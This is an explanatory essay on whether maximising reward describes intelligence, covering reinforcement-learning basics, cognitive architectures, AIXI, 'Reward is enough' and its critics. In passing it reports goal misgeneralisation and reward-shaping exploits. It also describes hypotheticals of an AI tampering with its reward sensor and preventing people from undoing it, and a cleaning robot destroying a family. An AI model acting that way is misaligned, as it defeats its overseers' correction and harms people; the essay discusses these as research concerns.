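# Reward functions and general intelligence: whether maximising reward describes how minds pursue goals

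## What a reward function is, and what a cognitive architecture is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the system receives after every action, and it measures how well things are going by a standard that a designer has chosen. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models. Psychologists, neuroscientists and people who worry about advanced AI have also adopted its vocabulary, and often describe a mind, natural or artificial, as something that maximises a reward function.

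Another tradition describes minds by their parts. Researchers who build cognitive architectures start by asking what kinds of memory a mind has, how it represents a goal, and how it chooses among possible actions. The two descriptions may be compatible, but that is hard to judge until both are stated fairly precisely.

### Agent, environment and return

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, count even the agent's body as part of the environment, including its sensors and motors. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a reward and picks an action. The environment changes in response and produces the next observation and reward.

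A robot delivers parcels in an office building. The agent is the program that chooses the turns; the wheels, the camera and the parcel belong to the environment. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. Here, each step earns −1 and handing over the parcel earns +10. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trip. A route of three steps returns 10 − 3 = 7 and a route of five steps returns 5, so a robot that maximises return takes the shorter route, although nobody instructed it to.

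Often researchers count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which they call discounting. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and shrink each reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the short route returns −1 − 0.9 + (0.81 × 9) = 5.39, where the 9 is the delivery reward minus the cost of the last step. The long route returns about 2.47. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so a robot three steps from the door would have no reason to prefer one direction over another, since any first step earns −1.

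A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be fixed ("left at the junction") or a set of probabilities. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. Without discounting, the spot one step from the door has a value of 9, the spot before it 8, and the start of the short route 7. If the policy chose between the two routes by coin toss, the start would have a value of 6.

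The junction shows the difference between reward and value, which are easy to confuse. Both turnings earn the same reward of −1, so the immediate reward doesn't help the robot choose. But the corridors beyond have different values, and the robot can compare them without tracing either route to its end, because the value of each spot already equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the spot after it.

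### Habits and maps

Nothing so far determines how the robot chooses. In a model-free method, the agent relies on stored values or habits. After many trips, the robot might have stored a value of 7 for turning left and 5 for turning right, so it turns left. In a model-based method, the agent uses a model of the world, here a floor plan, to predict before it moves where each series of turns would lead.

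The two robots have the same reward function and behave identically until something changes. Suppose the recipient moves to another office. The model-based robot needs one new fact and can then plan a new route. The model-free robot still has a value of 7 stored for the left turn, and it will keep turning left until enough wasted trips have lowered that value. Psychologists run much the same test on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot with little further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal as well as a habit. Many systems combine both methods.

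### Training with and without reward

A robot with four corridors can keep its values in a table. A robot that steers by camera images will hardly ever see the same image twice, so engineers replace the table with a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, they choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An algorithm computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The loss is part of the training procedure, and nothing in that procedure requires the network to contain a representation of it.

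Language models get most of their training before any reward is involved. In pretraining, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The text supplies the right answer at every position, and the network's predictions don't affect what it receives next.

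In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for the action it took but isn't told which action was correct or what reward the others would have brought, so it has to explore. Its actions also determine what it sees next. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the algorithm has to work out which of many steps led to it. The usual algorithms for networks, known as policy gradients, adjust the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

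The companies that build the most advanced models typically train them in four stages, according to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026): pretraining, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human judgements, and then reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is about understanding one's world, while language models only mimic people. Patel replied that nobody could predict trillions of words without building a model of the world that produced them, but Sutton did not accept this.

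### What an architecture adds

*Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, defines an architecture as the fixed structure that provides the frame for the mind's processing. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) says a cognitive architecture defines an agent's memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces, independently of any task. Learning can add to what the memory systems contain, but it cannot add a memory system or change how the parts are connected. Researchers built ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build general AI agents, though the two architectures have much the same overall plan.

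Suppose the delivery robot used such an architecture. Its working memory would hold its current situation and goals as explicit structures, such as "parcel for room 12" and "battery at 15 per cent". A long-term declarative memory would hold facts and past experiences, such as the floor plan and the location of the charger. A procedural memory would hold rule-like knowledge about when to do what. On each cycle, the architecture compares this procedural knowledge with the contents of working memory and selects a single internal action, which may fetch a fact, start a movement or alter a goal. In models of people, each selection takes around 50 milliseconds. In Laird's account, planning can consist of a long series of these cycles, without a separate planning module.

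Suppose the robot's battery runs low before it has delivered the parcel. The robot now has reason both to continue and to turn back, and its architecture needs a procedure for choosing between them. ACT-R selects one rule based on how well each rule matches working memory and on a stored number called the rule's utility. In Soar, rules propose and evaluate several actions at once. If the evaluations don't single out one action, Soar registers an impasse and creates a substate, a new workspace in working memory where the agent can reason about which action to choose.

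A reward function ranks outcomes and sets how much better or worse each one is. If the designer adds −50 for a flat battery, a flat battery is worse than a late parcel by a definite amount. The reward function doesn't specify whether the robot remembers where the charger is, whether it ever holds "recharge" as a goal, or how it decides, halfway down a corridor, to turn round.

Silver and colleagues formally define an agent as any function that takes the history of observations and actions and yields the next action, subject to limits on memory and computing power. They explicitly decline to discuss its nature. But defenders of reward are also interested in what is inside the agent. In a separate paper, Sutton (2022) proposed a common model of the agent, meant to serve several disciplines, with internal components for perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a model of the world.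 The cognitive architecture ACT-R, in turn, attaches numbers called utilities to ways of acting, so both camps use numerical values and internal components.

### Four roles of reward

People use the word "reward" for at least four different things.

- Task specification: a designer uses the reward to state what counts as success. For the robot, this means a delivered parcel and few steps.
- Explanation of abilities: an observer uses the reward to explain why the agent has some skill. The robot can read door numbers because a robot that could not would seldom collect its +10.
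- Training signal: an algorithm uses the reward to change the agent's parameters.
- Pursued goal: the reward, or the thing it measures, is what the agent steers towards once it is trained.

A reward function can have some of these roles without the others. If a programmer wrote the robot's route planner by hand, the reward function would still define the task and score the short route at 7, but it would not have been used to train anything.

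The engineers might instead train the robot with a different reward from the one that states the task. Deliveries are rare at first, so they add a bonus of +3 for each step closer to the door. A step forward now nets +2 and a step back nets -1, so the robot can pace to and fro indefinitely and earn +1 per pair of steps. Forty steps of pacing earn 20, while going straight to the door earns only 16. The engineers can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each step back. All complete routes from the same starting point then gain the same total bonus. The two returns become 16 and 14 instead of 7 and 5, and the short route is again the best. Abel and Ho discuss the general result that a bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best if it equals the change in some score of the agent's situation, whereas bonuses of other forms may.

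For arguments about AI, the most important gap between reward and goal arises when the reward function specifies the task correctly and training succeeds, but the robot still ends up pursuing something else. Suppose the recipient sat at the far end of the corridor in every training run. "Deliver the parcel" and "drive to the end of the corridor" then earned identical rewards, so the rewards could not train the robot to pursue one rather than the other. When the recipient later moves to a desk halfway along, the robot drives past it.

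In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game. It got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the designers of this experiment had specified the goal correctly. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour affected this agent's choice more than shape did.

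Brown and Young found the opposite tendency. They trained more than a hundred agents in mazes, with +1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape and −0.1 for every other step, and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. The reward favoured neither feature in either study, so the difference presumably comes from the networks and the images. The choices were also far from random. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Agents trained on one goal and then a different one kept some of their attraction to the features of the first.

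"Pursue" in these studies describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues concede that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall, might fit what their agent did, although their follow-up tests favoured "move right". The gap between reward and pursued goal also depends on training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a theoretical result: the failure can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when training finds the policy that minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable return across all environments. The available methods did not always find such a policy. Better training can narrow the gap, but someone who knows only the reward function still does not know what the trained agent will pursue.

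### The dispute

Defenders and critics disagree about how fully a reward and an environment describe a mind. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. Silver and colleagues go further and propose, in their reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They see no problem in leaving the machinery of thought unspecified, because an agent that did well in a rich enough world would need abilities such as memory and planning, and a good learner would acquire them. Critics such as Richard Loosemore answer that reward leaves out the machinery that needs explaining. Others object more narrowly that some goals do not fit into a standard reward function, that language models learned most of what they know from text, or that animals regulate several drives (hunger,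 thirst, temperature) rather than adding up one score.

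## The argument that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

The most ambitious case for reward rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about goals, and John McCarthy's definition of intelligence. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in 1998 as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

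Sutton claims that achieving a goal always comes down to maximising some reward, and McCarthy claims that intelligence is the computation needed to achieve goals. If both are right, a machine that could maximise any reward in any environment would have all the intelligence there is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) draw this conclusion in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, where they say the two claims together imply that anyone who solves reinforcement learning has solved AI. They add that the reverse may also hold, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly, whatever its builders called their method.

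In this argument, "reinforcement learning" means the problem of maximising reward, not the family of algorithms or the research field that share the name. The argument doesn't endorse any particular algorithm, so a cognitive architecture that achieved every goal would also count as a solution.

Both premises are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the field's dogmas. Researchers also use the word "goal" in two ways, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. It can mean maximising return or something concrete, like getting to the refrigerator. McCarthy's sentence most naturally refers to concrete goals, and the argument works only if the reward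 hypothesis can translate them into returns. As for intelligence, Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including reward optimisation, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

### Measuring intelligence without looking inside

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned much the same idea into an equation. They collected definitions of intelligence from experts and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An examiner cannot explain a task to a rat, or to an arbitrary machine, so they let reward convey it. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines whether that takes winning a game or solving a puzzle. An agent π then has the universal intelligence

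$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

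Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

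The resulting ranking is sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a crude learner that tabulates which actions tend to precede reward. Legg and Hutter also describe a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns 1/32 on the first step and 1/64 on the second, about 0.05 in all. Climbing earns nothing on the first step, but sliding down earns 1/4 on the second. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, so it scores lower than one that looks two rewards ahead and climbs. The equation therefore favours planning in this environment, although it has no term for planning.

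Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence appeals to defenders of reward because it places no limits on how the agent works. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside", and the definition applies equally to a lookup table, a neural network and a person pressing buttons.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving more weight to simpler ones, and after each observation it shifts its belief towards the environments that predicted it. It then works out how likely every possible future is and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody has to design a memory system or a set of concepts for AIXI, because it keeps its whole history and considers every hypothesis.

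Nobody can build AIXI either. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires trying all the shorter programs, but some of them run forever, and no general method can tell which. Even if the length of each environment's shortest program were known, calculating expected rewards over all futures would be infeasible in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the basis for a formal definition of intelligence, and says "the big crux" is that neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

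A further problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. They conceded that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI keep following it.

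They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the foolish policy they have chosen, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI starts out assigning it a high probability. While AIXI follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in the normal environment, so that probability never falls. Suppose the probability is 91 per cent and returns lie between 0 and 1. Deviating can then earn at most 0.09 in expectation, so AIXI will follow the policy for as long as its expected return is above 0.1. In a game with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could end up getting only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

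AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum if the examiner uses one reference machine and AIXI uses another. An agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to rule such machines out. Requiring that the machine be simple to translate into some standard machine leaves open which standard to choose. Forcing the agent to explore more would help, since AIXI fails because it never tests the threat, but exploring can kill an agent in a dangerous world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

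This matters for the reward argument. AIXI has unlimited computing power and pursues only reward, yet it can still behave stupidly forever because of its initial beliefs.

### One reward, many abilities

Silver and colleagues take a more practical approach in *Reward is enough*. They describe universal frameworks like AIXI as theoretical and incomputable, and they ask what an agent would need in a single very rich environment instead of scoring it across all environments.

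"Reward is enough" criticises the practice of giving each ability its own objective. Researchers have studied perception as object recognition, language as parsing or sentiment analysis, and social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. This approach specifies what each ability does, but doesn't explain why an agent should have it or how the separate solutions should fit together.

"Reward is Enough" uses a squirrel as its main example. Suppose the squirrel's reward is satiation, or not being hungry. In a real wood, nuts vary in shape and quality, lie under leaves or snow, and get stolen by other animals. A squirrel that stays well fed must presumably recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff other animals about where they are. It will therefore have perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence,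 though none of these is part of its reward. The variety of abilities comes from the demands of the wood, since a caged squirrel with a bowl that never empties would need almost none of them.

The reward can be arbitrary. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a corporation. They conclude that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards, provided the world is complicated enough.

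"Reward is enough" cautions in a footnote against confusing its claim with the reward hypothesis, under which every goal can be written as a reward. The paper's claim is about the abilities that develop in pursuit of a reward, and it doesn't require that every goal can be written as one. Even if some can't, collecting pebbles for a reward might still demand intelligence.

They also set aside a trivial version of their claim, which is that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence. The interesting claim is that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would still learn grammar, because being able to ask for help gets it more pebbles.

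Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that maximising reward can produce a range of abilities in practice. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own methods, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By maximising it, the program found new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory and to play safe when ahead, all within one system. The same algorithm trained on chess developed different skills, including piece mobility and king safety. Silver and colleagues grant that such examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces. Still, AlphaZero is better evidence than the squirrel example, which is an argument about what abilities a successful animal would need and doesn't show an agent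 acquiring them.

The hypothesis covers any agent that maximises reward well, however it came to do so. Silver and colleagues also make a riskier conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error will become such maximisers if they are powerful enough and their environment is rich enough, and that this could produce artificial general intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false, in which case it would explain a squirrel's intelligence without helping anyone build an agent with similar abilities.

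They leave the design of the agent to the rest of their field. Cognitive architectures, in their view, have the opposite defect, because they combine methods for tasks such as perception and motor control without an overall objective to justify the choice of parts. Abel and colleagues see a more general bias, which they call the "environment spotlight", in that the field tends to model environments carefully and agents hardly at all.

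### The objections the paper answers

Silver and colleagues consider whether some other principle might be enough for intelligence. They argue that learning to predict observations helps an agent understand its world but gives it no basis for choosing one action over another. Imitating people does teach an agent actions, but mostly ones that people already take. Similarly, a large recording of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can find out where its knowledge is wrong and correct it.

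Evolution is a harder case for "Reward is enough" because it produced the only general intelligence known when the paper was written, and nobody specified a reward. The paper treats reproductive success as one possible reward among many. According to the paper, evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward explains how that brain becomes an adult's.

"Reward is enough" also addresses whether a single number gives an agent too little information to learn from. A game of Go can last hundreds of moves and end in one bit of information. The paper's answer is that the agent can learn from more than the reward. The agent can learn to estimate value, which turns a rare reward into frequent feedback, and it can learn to predict its observations and plan with those predictions. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the paper's claim more modest than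 the title suggests, because reward is meant to be enough as an objective, and the agent may get most of its knowledge from elsewhere.

Some researchers prefer to give agents several objectives, or an explicit attitude to risk. Silver and colleagues regard these as special cases of the general problem. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct response to Silver and colleagues, disputes this and defends agents with more than one reward.

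### Roitblat's charges

In *Building artificial intelligence*, a TechTalks essay replying to the paper, Roitblat argues that the case is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares them to the student in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

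The charge is fair when applied to the word "intelligence". If intelligence just means success at goals, it is nearly true by definition that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. But the charge doesn't apply to the claim about particular abilities. Memory and bluffing can be defined without mentioning reward, so whether a hungry squirrel needs them depends on facts about squirrels and their environment, and the answer could have been no. Roitblat has a stronger objection, that the paper mostly lists cases that fit the hypothesis and seldom considers other explanations for them.

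His essay takes a better objection from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The arches of St Mark's in Venice leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, which artists have decorated. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, which were not put there to make room for the decoration. An ability might likewise be a by-product of some other part of the mind. An agent could then have the ability and be excellent at maximising reward, and it would still be false that it has the ability because the ability serves reward. *Reward is enough* offers no way to tell whether an ability is a by-product or exists because it serves reward.

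Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would gain. He says AlphaZero started with what its designers gave it: the rules, a network that turns a board position into move probabilities, a procedure for searching a tree of possible moves, and a setup for playing against itself. It could not pile up the Go stones or leave the table, and according to TechTalks, there is no evidence it could even play Monopoly.

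One reply is that selection among simple actions can produce complicated behaviour that nobody supplied. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves, and it found its openings itself. Similarly, a squirrel's muscles can make only a limited set of movements, but a plan for surviving the winter is a long sequence of them. This reply works as long as the agent can build the right sequence from its available movements and gets some reward for partial success, but the mouse meets neither condition.

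The other reply is that Silver and colleagues never claimed that learning starts from nothing. They write that a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it can learn about lions, and that a reward-maximising agent will have such knowledge from evolution or from its designer. A reader commenting on Roitblat's essay likewise calls the blank slate a straw man. Roitblat's evidence that they assume a blank slate is a sentence from an earlier paper on AlphaZero, which did describe learning as "tabula rasa", but meant without human knowledge of the particular game.

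But if the designer may build in whatever the agent needs, as this second reply allows, "reward is enough" no longer helps an engineer decide how much to build in. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to equip the gazelle. Someone building a robot has to know which structure to supply by hand and which the robot can learn in a reasonable time, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which is which.

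Roitblat also remarks that reward does nothing without an environment. Slides for a McGill University course, COMP 579, seem to agree, suggesting that a better title for the article by Silver and colleagues might be "Interaction + Goals are enough". The slides name no lecturer, so the suggestion cannot safely be credited to Doina Precup, a co-author of the article who teaches at McGill. They describe the article as a thought experiment and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". The alternative title is more accurate, because the wood a squirrel lives in explains its abilities at least as much as its hunger does.

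### Agents that set their own problems

Silver and Sutton returned to the theme in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that AI has relied mainly on data produced by people, and that further progress will depend on agents that learn from their own interaction with the world. These agents' rewards would be based on the consequences of their actions.

Sutton has since been promoting a design for such an agent, called OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), which he presented at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. The design also bears on one of Roitblat's complaints, that a general intelligence would have to choose its own goals and representations, which human designers have so far chosen for the machine. Hu (2026), in a Chinese news report whose title translates as *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI must evolve on its own, like a baby*, describes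 how OaK is meant to work.

In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that runs for many steps and then stops, such as "go to the charger". The delivery robot, if built to this design, would notice features that matter, such as being at the charger or having an open door in front of it, without being told which ones were worth learning about. For each feature, it would set itself the problem of bringing that feature about and learn an option that solves it. It would also learn a model of what happens when it uses each option. It could then plan in large steps, from the charger to the lift to room 12, without considering each turn of its wheels. Its reward would still come from delivering parcels.

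Sutton wants these models to hold high-level knowledge, such as whether a person would be happy if they took a particular job. He criticises the industry's current "world models" as low-level simulators of physics. He also wants designers to build in no knowledge of the agent's particular world, not even that space has three dimensions. The agent should learn that from its actions, observations and rewards while it is running. This is also why Sutton doubts language models, which take their knowledge from people.

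No working version of OaK exists. According to Hu, Sutton said that the design is complete in theory but that he cannot implement it yet, and that artificial general intelligence may be five, ten or even twenty years away. So there are no results to compare with AlphaZero's, and no way to tell whether an agent left to choose its own subproblems would choose useful ones. A rich environment has an enormous number of features, most of which are not worth controlling.

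A week before the talk, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Silver has also started his own company.

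If Oak Lab succeeds, it will have used a good deal of structure. OaK leaves the choice of subproblems to the agent, but Sutton has specified that the agent will have features, options, a model that predicts the options' outcomes, and a planner that uses the model. These parts are the same for every task, which brings OaK close to what Laird means by a cognitive architecture. Reward would give all the parts a common purpose, but Sutton did not derive them from reward.

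## The objection that reward leaves out the machinery of thought

Silver and colleagues left the design of the agent to the rest of their field. Five years earlier, Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI, had argued that the design is the part that needs explaining. His essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* appeared on the forum LessWrong on 31 October 2016 (GreaterWrong mirror, 2016).

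Loosemore accepts reinforcement learning on a small scale. He thinks it happens in the human brain, and that it works wherever the reward is clear and the possible courses of action are short and few. He objects to "global" reinforcement learning, in which maximising reward controls a whole mind. A whole mind gets few clear rewards, and some of its courses of action take years. Someone who puts up with several poor years at college and then gets a good job did not learn to do this by trying college many times and noticing that it led to a good job.

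His other example is a student in a library, working on an equation that calls for L'Hôpital's rule from calculus. She could apply the rule, climb on the table and sing, or drive home for a sandwich. On the simplest reinforcement account, she applies the rule because she once happened to do so with the same equation and something pleasant followed. But she may never have seen this equation before. A defender of reinforcement can say that she remembers similar equations or predicts where each step will lead, but then her memory or predictions explain her choice. Loosemore calls such additions "extra machinery". He thinks a realistic account of a mind needs so much of it that the reward becomes one number among thousands and explains very little.

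Loosemore wrote the essay because he thought this mattered for AI safety. DeepMind's Atari-playing program had learned to maximise its game score, and Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had asked what a far more capable learner of that kind might do. He suggested that it might tamper with its reward sensor so that the sensor always reported the maximum, and then stop people from undoing the change. Loosemore replied that nobody had expanded such a program into a general intelligence, and that the method could not scale that far. If he was right, researchers were taking donations to prevent a danger that could not arise.

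### What behaviourism could not explain

Much of Loosemore's confidence comes from the history of psychology. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), B. F. Skinner described experiments in which a rat pressed a lever more often after pressing it had produced a food pellet. Behaviourists hoped to explain all behaviour this way, including human behaviour. Loosemore describes their picture of the link between action and reward as "basically a single wire with a strength number on it". This description fits Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull, who theorised about connections that grow stronger with reward, better than it fits Skinner, who preferred not to theorise about what happened inside the animal.

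By 1930, Edward Tolman had evidence that rats can learn without reward. He and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. The first group always found food at the end and entered fewer and fewer blind alleys. The second group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, it was making about as few errors as the first group. One reward could hardly have taught the rats 14 correct turns. They must have learned the layout while they wandered about unrewarded, then used what they knew once food gave them a reason to, a pattern psychologists call latent learning.

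Tolman's experiment is strong evidence against model-free reinforcement learning. After ten days without food, all of a model-free learner's stored values would be zero. The first meal would raise the value of the last junction, and the effect would take many more runs to spread back to the start. A model-based learner would only have to add the food to its map, but it can still be maximising reward. Tolman showed that his rats acquired knowledge without food, which is compatible with their using that knowledge to get food.

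In his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Noam Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms for animal experiments did not explain speech. In the laboratory, an experimenter can identify the stimulus and the reinforcement before the animal responds. Skinner applied the same terms to speech, so that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some subtle property of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said that it was hanging crooked or clashed with the wallpaper. The theorist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory predicts nothing. Skinner used "reinforcement" just as loosely, applying it to people who talk to themselves and writers who hope for readers in later centuries. Chomsky added that children understand and produce sentences they have never heard, and that nobody had shown they need careful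 reinforcement from their parents to learn to do so.

The complaint about elastic terms applies to anyone who explains a person's behaviour by choosing a reward function afterwards. It applies much less to engineers, who write down the reward before training begins. AlphaZero's designers did this and could then observe whether it learned to play well.

Loosemore concludes from this history that reinforcement learning is now irrelevant to explaining human cognition. That claim was already too strong in 2016, since neuroscientists had been using reinforcement learning for about twenty years to explain the activity of dopamine cells. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a theory of the mind needs maps, concepts and plans.

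### Glukhov's charge

Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan, directly accused "Reward is enough" of behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the charge, arguing that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike the behaviourists' animal, can build and use an internal state. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that even the most radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but regarded an animal's genes and history of reinforcement as more important. He also matches the behaviourists' stimuli to states, their responses to actions, and their reinforcement and punishment to reward. Skinner explained language by the advantages people gain when they can give each other advice and warnings, and Silver and colleagues explain it by the reward an agent gains when it can influence others.

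Behaviourism and the reward hypothesis do resemble each other, but only in how they explain why abilities exist. According to a passage that Glukhov himself quotes, behaviourism declined mainly because it tried to explain behaviour without referring to inner mental activity. Silver and colleagues expect their agents to have plenty of inner activity. Loosemore's complaint that they don't describe it is fair, but they don't deny that it matters.

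Glukhov also discusses an example from "Reward is enough", a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. Silver and colleagues argue that the robot would need perception, memory and the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to impose constraints and check them again when a parakeet or a toddler arrives. So some of the intelligence in the robot's good behaviour comes from the designer. This is a serious problem for anyone building the robot, but it weakens the claim about abilities less, because a robot that could get rid of a resisting family would also need perception and planning.

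Glukhov's most ambitious argument is that optimisation cannot produce inventions. Suppose a sense organ sends the same signal to the brain several times to guard against errors. If each transmission fails one time in ten, and the penalty is 100 for an error and 1 for each copy, then the expected penalty is 11 with one copy, 3 with two and 3.1 with three, so two copies are best. If the penalty for an error is 1,000, three are best. Evolution could find such a number by trial and error. But engineers use block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can detect and repair mistakes much more efficiently. Adjusting the number of copies would never produce a block code, and Glukhov concludes that only people could have thought of one.

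He is right, as Roitblat was, that an optimiser can't leave the space of options it searches, but that space can be large enough to contain inventions. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The best method known before then needed 49. AlphaTensor played a game that people had designed for the purpose, and it received a penalty for every multiplication it used.

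### A problem or a mechanism

Several readers of the 2016 essay told Loosemore that he had misunderstood the term "reinforcement learning". The standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, applies it to any method that solves the problem of maximising reward, including one that builds a detailed model of the world and plans years ahead. One commenter gave the simplest method, which is to predict the future reward of each action by any means and then take the best action. He added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first successful Go program, did not try every line of play, because its networks ruled out most moves almost at once.

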